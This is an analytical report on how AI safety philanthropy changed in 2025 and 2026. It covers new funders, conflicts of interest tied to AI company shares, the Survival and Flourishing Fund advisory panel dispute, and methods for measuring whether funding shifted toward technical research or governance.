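Coefficient Giving strengthened its own policy work in 2026 by hiring Caleb Watney as its first Managing Director of Public Policy. Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes scientific and technological progress. Coefficient Giving said he would lead its US AI policy work, its economic growth fund and its government relations, to "help governments navigate the challenges and opportunities of transformative AI".

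Putting AI safety and economic growth under one person makes it harder for critics to claim that Coefficient Giving opposes technology. It could also cause disagreements about particular bills, because a rule that slows AI development may delay some of its economic benefits. The appointment was not a decision to fund election campaigns, which the announcement did not mention.

Coefficient Giving also addressed the suspicion that it might profit from the policies it supports. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity instead of giving grants. On October 22, 2026, it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. This was meant to keep their AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in companies that the policies would affect. Coefficient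 Giving expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027, according to the charity's website, which Manifund cites, but the shares' future value is uncertain.

Under the rule, if Coefficient Giving invests $10 million in a company that makes tools for AI audits, and a new law requiring audits triples the company's value, the $20 million gain goes to buy bed nets and none of it goes to Coefficient Giving's AI program. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a weaker one, because Coefficient Giving also cares about malaria, and a gain for the Against Malaria Foundation still advances that goal. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, $276 million paid jointly with GiveWell, was for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

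A rule about new investments does not cover what donors already own. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. The Next Web makes a similar point about the gifts expected from AI company employees, whose money would come from the same few companies. A donor with shares in Anthropic might sincerely support a law that also helps Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell from the rule which motive mattered more.

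### The dispute at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had a harder time deciding which advocacy to support. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that organizes its grant rounds, can refuse to carry out a grant that the evaluators have recommended, and in 2026 it did so. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote on September 9 that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions", and that some recommended applications had not gone ahead.

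The company said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". The first limit is easy to defend, but the second depends much more on judgment, because a campaign to halt AI development may seem inflammatory to one reader and honest to another.

According to Manifund, Tallinn's own priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, committees that can veto AI projects, and off-switches. Most of these would require new laws, and strict laws rarely pass without strong public arguments. This made the fund organizers' task especially difficult, because they were trying to support these policies while avoiding some of the methods that advocates use to get them passed.

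To help decide, the company invited outside organizations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine participants: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank. The panel has no vote, although early messages to the evaluators had said it could approve or veto grants. The company later called this a miscommunication, and Ashkie took responsibility for it.

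That error probably explains part of the backlash. The S-process lets one enthusiastic evaluator win money for a project that others dislike, and a veto would have let cautious people at outside organizations block such a project. Even without a veto, a negative opinion can influence the company's decision, so unusual advocacy projects now face an obstacle that did not exist in earlier rounds.

The company wanted the panel members' advice because they know the field well, but they may also compete with the applicants for money and attention, or favor a different political strategy. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, has its own lobbying arm. The company usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but shows individual responses only to its staff and the donors. This lets members speak freely, but it also makes it hard for an applicant to find out whether a rival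 objected.

In a separate case in October, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth kept an advance that the fund had already paid. The fund did not object to his proposed work, so a researcher with no interest in politics could also lose funding over public remarks.

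The company expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more chaos, because it thinks more AI grants would then carry serious risks. But the public would probably also be most willing to listen to advocates at such times. A donor who becomes more cautious then may avoid funding something harmful, but may also miss the best chance to change the law.

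## New donors and new funds, 2025 and 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's disputed 2026 round was its first since 2023 with a second donor. Dustin Moskovitz is paying for $29.0 million of the grants and Jaan Tallinn for $34.1 million, according to Manifund. Tallinn financed the whole $34.3 million round in 2025, so all of the growth in 2026 came from Moskovitz.

Other donors were arriving, and many in the field expected far more money from people who owned shares in AI companies. Most of that money had not reached any charity by December 2026.

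### Coefficient Giving opens its funds

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as part of an effort to work with more donors besides Good Ventures. It also wanted a new name because some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI and some applicants had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. At the same time, it turned its program areas into funds, so a donor can now support its AI work without also paying for, say, its work on farm animals.

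Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization gave over $1 billion in 2025. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as in 2024. These totals cover all causes, including malaria and housing, and the letter gives no separate figure for AI.

Good Ventures, a longtime donor, still funded most of the growth in Coefficient Giving's AI grants. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, more than twice what it had given to AI safety from all sources in 2025. It was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom had billions of dollars to give.

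Muehlhauser, who wrote the May announcement, thought the field was short of grantmakers rather than money. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and wrote that with one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. This puzzled a commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because that fund's part-time evaluators allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter could immediately name five organizations that could make good use of another $10 million.

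Muehlhauser replied that a good organization might still need money because it wanted funders other than Coefficient Giving, because its extra spending would be useful but not useful enough to fund, or because his staff had not had time to look at it again. The first reason explains why new donors matter even when the largest one has more money than it can spend, since a group with several donors can keep operating if it loses one.

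### The new and enlarged funders

The table gives Manifund's estimates of AI safety funding. Some of the money is counted twice because these funders also give to one another, and most of the 2026 figures are the funders' own targets.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Catastrophic risks from AI, broadly defined |
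| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | Biological and cyber defense, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Varies with the donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Up to $100M, including other causes | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Extinction risk, limits on AI, positive uses of AI |
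| Lightcone Commons | None | $45M | Chosen by its evaluators |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10M | Six subjects, from loss of control to power concentration |

Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year and runs its own funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Longview listed a $200 million target on a hiring page it has since taken down, and later said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

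Macroscopic was founded in 2019 and has had two earlier names. It is the only funder in the table that lists cooperation between advanced AI systems as a priority. This includes how AI agents that represent rival companies could avoid a destructive conflict.

Astralis, a British organization with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It looks for neglected work in Europe and Asia, including China. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute, which Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had also funded. By August 2026 it had "mobilized" more than $60 million for the year, a figure that may include pledges as well as payments.

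The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026. It covers loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, power concentration, AI's gradual effects on people, and international agreements and how to verify them. In 2016, Karnofsky had found one other private funder working on AI risk on a scale similar to his own. Beckers could start with a broad list because other donors had already built a field around most of these subjects.

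The OpenAI Foundation has three programs, covering AI resilience, life sciences and civil society, and is preparing another on AI's economic effects. It has no application process for AI safety work.

Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's latest attempt to speed up grantmaking, opened in July 2026. It uses a version of the S-process in which donors who want to support the same project split the grant in proportion to how much each is giving away. If Tallinn were giving away $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and both wanted a group to receive $300,000, Tallinn would pay $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. Neither would gain by waiting for the other to pay first, a problem Habryka had earlier called "donor-chicken". Lightcone Commons charges donors a 5% fee, two-fifths of which goes to the evaluators.

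A tentative list of first-round donors totaled about $24 million, including those same sums from Tallinn and Moskovitz. By November, Lightcone Commons expected the round to reach $45 million, so either the listed donors gave more or others joined. Lightcone Commons had not published the grants.

These funds are less independent than they appear in the table. Tallinn and Moskovitz finance both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Mowshowitz, Soares and Scott Alexander have evaluated grants for both. An applicant whom these people dislike has therefore gained fewer new chances than one would expect from the number of new funds.

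### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. Its annual grantmaking had already fallen from $5–6 million through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund. Few others funded AI safety in 2017, but many now make the same kinds of grants. The fund had relied on part-time managers who also did research or ran organizations, because such people are more likely to notice promising ideas that are out of fashion. But handling many small grants works best with dedicated staff, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them.

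The fund's choice of grants was also limited because it belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which carried the legal risk and could suffer if a grant turned out badly. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy caused the most trouble, and many of the grants that most excited the manager were of these kinds. Over time, the manager had begun to avoid grants that would be hard for the Centre to handle. The fund's stated priorities had not changed, so donors could not have learned this from them.

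About $2.8 million of the remaining money went to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its fees on this money because Habryka was involved in both organizations. A commenter welcomed the waiver but pointed out that a larger conflict of interest remained, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing the grants.

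The other $0.9 million went to the new Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It took over making small early grants, usually below $150,000, to anyone with a promising project. The old fund covered the long-term future in general, though it had come to fund mostly AI work. The new one funds work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved, but it will consider a few grants for AI welfare and for making good futures better.

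EA Funds argued for taking applications from anyone at any time. Coefficient Giving's governance team had decided against this when it closed its open call in January 2026, so the field benefits from having both approaches.

BlueDot Impact has taken over much of the small-grant funding for individuals. It made about 1,250 grants worth $9.1 million in the first ten months of 2026, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a typical year. But more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from one Coefficient Giving grant, so this kind of funding now depends more on the largest donor.

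Smaller donors have lost some options. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give more, had offered on its donation platform. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the group could not rely on its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to judge that fund's successor, which had a different team and scope.

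### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an initial offering at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the founders, the employees and the company as three possible sources of charitable money.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. The same shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give or to whom, and may have to wait up to a year before selling or giving away most of their shares.

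Anthropic's founders will not lose control of the company by giving away shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the founders set up, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A separate trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's shareholders bear the cost. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and if they put the shares in donor-advised funds, the money can stay there indefinitely.

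The company has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of its total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half.

Safety groups cannot assume that they will receive much of this money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists as possible uses large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers, and says that Anthropic does its own safety research in-house. As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

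The next table separates pledges and commitments from money that had reached recipients.

| Source | Amount promised or set aside | How firm it is | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112B at the offering price | Pledge they can withdraw | None counted toward the pledge |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | About $76B at $95 a share | Pledged shares, mostly locked until 2027 | No total |
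| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B on November 23 | Shares set aside in a company Anthropic owns | None announced |
| Anthropic, for San Francisco Bay Area charities | $50M through 2027 | Commitment | First $500,000 |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40M | Gift | $40M |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programs | $815M by September | Seven announced commitments | Nearly $200M |

Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits. Its clearest payments related to AI safety so far are its political donations to Public First Action.

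The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the promise no longer appears on the fund's website.

It is also unclear what Anthropic's staff want to fund. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for gifts. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Some employees may become less willing to fund safety groups that criticize their employer, while others may want to fund those groups.

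The prospect of these gifts has already changed what funders do. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, largely because it expected more money from Good Ventures and other donors in later years. EA Funds thinks AI safety needs a similar surge, because the organizations that would use the new money take time to build. Small grants for this purpose are a sensible bet, since a funder loses little money if an organization fails. It is riskier for a group to hire dozens of people in expectation of gifts that depend on one company's share price, as grantees who had counted on FTX found in 2022.

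### Which subjects depend on one donor

Coefficient Giving gave about 70% of the money from funders on Manifund's list in 2025 and may give a little over half in 2026. Technical safety probably depends on it most. Its technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million, before most of the new funders had given much. Schmidt Sciences, by comparison, gave $10 million to AI safety research that year. If Good Ventures halved its AI giving, the field would lose about $500 million a year. The other funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, but much of that is for other subjects.

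Work on AI welfare grew only after Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund supported it, while Good Ventures stayed out. Work on power concentration also began without money from Good Ventures, the largest donor. It started through the Future of Life Institute, and Longview's donors may now expand it. Few funders besides Astralis have made safety work in Asia a priority, so that work may come to depend on Astralis as technical safety depends on Good Ventures.

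Coefficient Giving had already increased its funding for defense against biological attack severalfold when the OpenAI Foundation made the area a priority. A new donor would make the work less dependent on one funder without changing what the field studies.

### How priorities pass between donors and advisers

Donors can shift an adviser's priorities by choosing among its funds. Coefficient Giving accepts that its partners may not divide their money the way its staff think best. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that working with more donors would tempt the organization to become cautious and avoid subjects that seem strange. Good Ventures' refusal to fund AI welfare in 2024 shows how strong a donor's influence can be.

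Advisers also influence donors, especially new donors with no staff. Someone who has just become rich from AI shares will probably not know whether auditors or alignment researchers need money more, and an adviser's list of funding gaps is an obvious place to start. If ten such donors follow the same adviser, their giving will all reflect that adviser's judgment.

However, donors do not always do what advisers recommend. In 2024, outside donors turned down most of the proposals that Open Philanthropy recommended to them from its governance call. They may have had better information, other priorities, or less money to spend.

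People who change jobs also carry priorities from one funder to another. Lundin, who also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, ran Astralis's AI grants before joining the Transformative AI Fund. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

### Money from the companies the field watches

Safety groups test AI companies' models, criticize the companies' plans and propose laws to restrict them. A donor whose wealth is in those companies' shares loses money when this work succeeds. If a new law cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the Public Benefit Fund would lose about $7.4 billion, based on its November 23 value. That is more than seven times what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. A group that hopes for a grant can work out which projects the donor would dislike, so the donor's interests can affect its choices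 even if nobody threatens it.

Anthropic has promised that its fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. This removes one way to use charity for political influence, but Anthropic can still fund political work with its other money, as it did with Public First Action. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so its grants are not independent of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's large stake in OpenAI creates a similar conflict. If the foundation published a list of its AI resilience grants, outsiders could at least check whether it funds OpenAI's critics.

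A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025, but did not name it. They therefore do not gain personally when Anthropic does well. If the nonprofit funds AI safety, though, the field's budget would still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

Rules about owning shares also do not cover jobs. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Berger wrote that some people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. A grantmaker who may want such a job later has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even without owning any of their shares.

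Astralis has the strictest rule on donations. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. As Manifund describes it, the rule does not mention outside investors, so people who got rich from AI shares without working at an AI company could apparently still give. The rule cuts Astralis off from what may become the field's largest source of gifts, and it excludes employees willing to fund criticism of their own employer. But it suits the work Astralis is now considering, the oversight of AI companies, because a company can easily discount the findings of an inspector whose salary comes from a competitor's shares.

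## What the grant records show about the shift

A funder can announce a new priority and then spend very little on it, so stated priorities are weak evidence of a shift. Grant records are better evidence, although they are incomplete and people categorize them differently. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety research appears to have grown faster than its other AI spending between 2024 and 2025, rising from about 27% to 45% of the published totals. Spending on the other work also increased.

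### How to count a donor's priorities

Adding up all the funders' grants to measure the shift would count some money twice, because funders give to one another. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so a total that includes both has to leave out grants between them.

The next step is to list each grant with its date, amount and length. Counting all of a three-year grant in the year of the award reflects what the funder decided that year, while spreading it evenly over the three years is closer to what the recipient can spend each year.

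Each grant then needs a category. Most counts sort grants by type of work, such as technical research, governance or field-building, rather than by risk, so even a perfect count of technical grants would not show how much donors spent on misalignment. In 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do. According to Berger, governments and AI companies were already using some of these tests to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. The grants paid for technical research, but that use of the tests concerns misuse rather than misalignment.

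Some grants also pay for several kinds of work. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.675 million over three years to FAR.AI, a technical safety group. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* describes the grant as funding a larger technical research team, a new internship and fellowship program, and a governance team. The table shows what this grant adds to the 2025 totals under four reasonable rules for counting it.

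| Rule | Technical research | Field-building | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the main purpose, in the year of the award | $28.7M | $0 | $0 |
| All to the main purpose, one-third each year | $9.6M | $0 | $0 |
| Equal parts, in the year of the award | $9.6M | $9.6M | $9.6M |
| Equal parts, one-third each year | $3.2M | $3.2M | $3.2M |

The amount attributed to technical research varies ninefold. An equal split probably understates it, because FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. FAR.AI also described the new governance team as a "technical governance division" that would connect technical findings with policy, so some of its work might count as technical.

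Open Philanthropy's program labels do not reliably identify its AI grants or separate technical work from policy work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records another $6.65 million, for events and outreach in both safety research and governance. Open Philanthropy filed that grant under a program for all global catastrophic risks, so a search of its AI program would miss 19% of the $35.3 million in the two grants. The AI program funds both technical and policy work. Its grants include $11.5 million to a think tank, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

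Finally, a count of grants should include both dollars and shares. A subject's share of total funding can fall while the dollars it receives grow, and a reader who sees only the share may think a donor has lost interest in it.

### What the earlier counts found

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, adds up the grants in the main funders' databases. It counts work on risks from advanced AI and excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. By this definition, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of all its giving. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million.

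McAleese also estimated that AI companies spent about $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied guesses about the size of their safety teams by typical salaries, then roughly doubled the result to cover other costs. That estimate is now old, and it probably left out much of what the companies spent on computing power.

The overview is useful for measuring growth, which averaged about $13 million a year, but much less useful for measuring a change in priorities, because it does not separate funding for technical research from funding for governance. It also counts multi-year grants in the year they were awarded, which makes Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate sharply. It omits a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which was nearly twice Open Philanthropy's overall total.

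A count of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round accounts for mixed grants more carefully by giving a low and a high estimate of AI funding. Its compiler looked at the websites of 89 recipients and assigned each to one or two causes. The low estimate, $28.2 million or 82% of the round, includes only groups that clearly work mainly on AI. The high estimate, $30.6 million or 89%, also includes the full grants of groups that do some AI work. AI received most of the money under either estimate.

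In a rougher tally of the 2024 round, about $15 million of the $21.1 million paid out, including advances, is labeled as AI, or 71%. Some recipients have no label, including MIRI and Kulveit's group in Prague, which both work on AI, so part of the apparent rise between the two years comes from better labeling. Both counts also treat AI as a single category, so they would not show a move from research to lobbying. The 2024 AI total includes both $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and $639,000 for MATS, a program that trains safety researchers.

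The dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, compiled in July 2026, separates governance from technical work. It records that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical work received $24.6 million. The compiler concluded that governance "exploded" after ChatGPT.

The yearly governance figures leave out the largest governance grants of the period, which Open Philanthropy made to CSET at Georgetown University: $55 million over five years in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years in August 2021. The dataset shows $3.6 million for governance in 2021, a year in which Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown alone $46.9 million. Spreading the grants over their terms would not explain the gap, because one-fifth of the first grant is $11 million and the dataset shows only $1.5 million for 2020.

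The table adds back the Georgetown grants in two ways. The last column spreads the two multi-year grants evenly over their terms, starting in the year of the award, and counts the whole $8 million in 2021.

| Year | Governance money in the dataset | With Georgetown, by year of award | With Georgetown, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4M | $0.4M | $0.4M |
| 2019 | No figure | At least $55.0M | At least $11.0M |
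| 2020 | $1.5M | $1.5M | $12.5M |
| 2021 | $3.6M | $50.5M | $35.6M |
| 2022 | $10.3M | $10.3M | $34.3M |
| 2023 | $18.4M | $18.4M | $42.4M |

Comparing 2023 with 2018 is misleading because 2018 was the last year before Open Philanthropy's biggest commitment to AI policy. By year of award, governance funding was still 46 times as high in 2023 as in 2018, because the missing grants fall between those two years. Neither way of counting the grants suggests a surge after ChatGPT. By year of award, governance funding peaked in 2019 and fell by almost two-thirds between 2021 and 2023. If the grants are spread over the years they cover, it grew by about 24% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT, but most of the increase since 2018 had already happened.

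Spreading out the Georgetown money also raises governance's share of combined governance and technical funding in 2023 from 43% to 63%, though a fair comparison would spread out multi-year technical grants as well. The dataset may also count some of the Georgetown money as technical spending. It shows Open Philanthropy's technical spending peaking at $81.7 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy filed the Georgetown grants under AI risk, and if the technical figure includes them, the true technical total for that year was closer to $35 million.

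### Coefficient Giving's own totals

Coefficient Giving's published totals are more complete than outside counts of its grants. It gave the technical safety figures in March 2026, and the combined figures come from its September post. The second row of the table is the combined figures minus the technical safety figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | $46M | $157M | No total yet |
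| Other work in the combined total | $122M | $194M | No total yet |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected |
| Technical share | 27% | 45% | Unknown |

If the two sets of figures use matching definitions, Coefficient Giving's technical funding more than tripled while its funding for the other work rose by 59%. About 61% of the added money went to technical research. Technical research's share of the funding therefore grew in the same year that Coefficient Giving renamed its AI program and Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds.

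Berger wrote that better AI models had made it easier to study safety through experiments. By early 2025 the field had enough promising research questions but was short of money and people to work on them. Coefficient Giving responded with a detailed public call for technical proposals and a faster approval process. It was also making up for slow spending in 2024. Berger's explanation has little to do with a preference for technical work over policy.

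It is unclear whether the combined totals include governance. Coefficient Giving describes them as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which would exclude governance if taken literally. But the same post's examples include a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* also treats policy safeguards as part of its safety and security work.

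In his May 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants of every kind that year. The September total is about the same size, which also suggests that it includes governance, but Coefficient Giving may just have raised its plans over the summer.

The technical share almost certainly rose, whether or not the totals include governance grants. Suppose the totals exclude governance, and that governance received nothing in 2024, the assumption least favorable to a rise. The technical share would then have stayed at 27% only if governance had received about $222 million in 2025. Manifund found $409 million of 2025 grants in the two public funds that it counts as Coefficient Giving's AI safety work, which is $58 million more than the $351 million total for 2025. If all of that $58 million went to governance,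 the technical share in 2025 was 38%.

Field-building makes the size of the rise much less certain. Much of the field-building money trains technical researchers, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. If half of the other work in each year supported technical research, the technical share would have been 64% in 2024 and 72% in 2025. The increase would then be about 9 percentage points instead of 17, and technical research would have made up more than half of the portfolio in both years.

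Sorting the grants by risk would lower the 2024 figure. If all $25 million for testing AI agents counted as work on misuse, $21 million of technical funding would remain, about an eighth of the combined total. No similar breakdown exists for 2025, so it is impossible to say how misalignment's share changed.

Even the 2024 total for technical funding varies by source. Berger first estimated it at roughly $50 million and a year later at $46 million, while the 323-event dataset, based on the public grants database, puts it at about $28 million. Measured from the $28 million figure, technical funding rose almost sixfold in 2025. McAleese's estimate for 2023 is also $46 million, but it covers AI safety more generally, so its match with Berger's later figure does not show that technical funding was flat between 2023 and 2024.

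The list of subjects that funders support has grown much more than the newest subjects' share of the money. The higher estimate for the Future of Life Institute's program on power concentration is $5.6 million, and the Prague group that developed the idea of gradual disempowerment was recommended $706,000 in 2025. Together, these amounts equal less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving committed to its AI portfolio that year. Funders of AI welfare have published too few totals to include.

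### How a few large grants change the shares

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Grants of this size can change each subject's share of total funding even if the funder funds the other subjects as before.

The $160 million grant to the alignment group Resolution is larger than Coefficient Giving's total technical funding for 2025. Adding it to the 2025 portfolio would raise the technical share from 45% to 62%, with no cut to governance or field-building.

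It is also unclear how much of the grant belongs in 2026. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and for infrastructure that Resolution shares with them. A count by recipient would therefore assign all the money to Resolution, although some will pay for work elsewhere.

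Redwood Research is receiving more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year if split evenly. That is over three times the $10.7 million it received from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The full grants to Resolution and Redwood total at least $230 million, or 23% of a $1 billion portfolio. Resolution's base amount and Redwood's first year alone total about $143 million. With either total, the technical share could be higher or lower than in 2025, because most of the 2026 money is in other grants.

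The three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI is harder to classify. Epoch tests AI models, collects data on AI progress and is starting new work on the economics of AI. Someone could reasonably call this technical research, governance or an effort to improve public reasoning. If the whole grant is counted in 2026, changing its category moves almost 7% of the year's expected total.

These sums are far larger than the typical grant. In McAleese's data, the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety was about $257,000, while the average was $1.67 million because a few grants were so large. Resolution's grant was more than 600 times the median. Shares of total funding therefore mostly reflect where the largest grants went. Counting the grants as well, and recalculating the shares without the largest few, helps show what a funder's staff spend their time on.

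### What unpublished grants do to the count

The public database is a poor guide to grantmaking in 2026. Manifund found 75 grants worth $240.6 million in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund and 13 worth $46.3 million in a second fund for catastrophic risks. The total of $287 million is less than the amount committed in August. The database did not include the grants to Resolution or Redwood, or the $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

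Since all three support technical research, their absence makes technical work look smaller than it is. Technical grants made up 45% of the 2025 total. If they made up the same share of the public list, adding just Resolution and Redwood would raise that share to about 69%. The other unpublished grants could raise or lower that figure.

Some of the missing grants may appear later, but others may not. Berger wrote in 2025 that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organization's work because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organization raised or directed in 2024. The omission matters most for subjects that Good Ventures has declined to support, because a count of its grants could be zero even if other donors were funding the subject on the same advisers' recommendation.

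Old entries change as well. The 2025 total for the second fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, probably because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants. Two people using the same method a month apart could get different results, so a careful count needs to include the date its author copied the records.

Other funders, such as the OpenAI Foundation, publish even less. Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $15 million in 2025, but individual grants account for only 9% of the money Manifund attributes to the fund across all years. Counts based on public records therefore reflect the priorities of the more open funders, especially Good Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

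Manifund tries to fill these gaps with its database, Trace. It tracks more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion in total, and uses best guesses where a funder reports nothing. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and that some may be wrong. Trace is still probably the best starting point for a count by risk, because a person could check the labels on the few hundred largest grants, which account for most of the money.

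### What government money adds

Government programs account for about $339 million, or 44%, of the $764 million in the 323-event dataset's list of individual grants and budgets. The compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

| Program | Amount in the dataset | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159M | Initial £100M budget plus the Alignment Project |
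| UK research agency ARIA | $74M | Program budget |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5M | Budget for five years |
| US National Science Foundation | $20M | Two years of research grants |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7M | Budget for four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10M | Funding in 2024 |
| US defense research agency DARPA | $10M | One program in fiscal 2024 |
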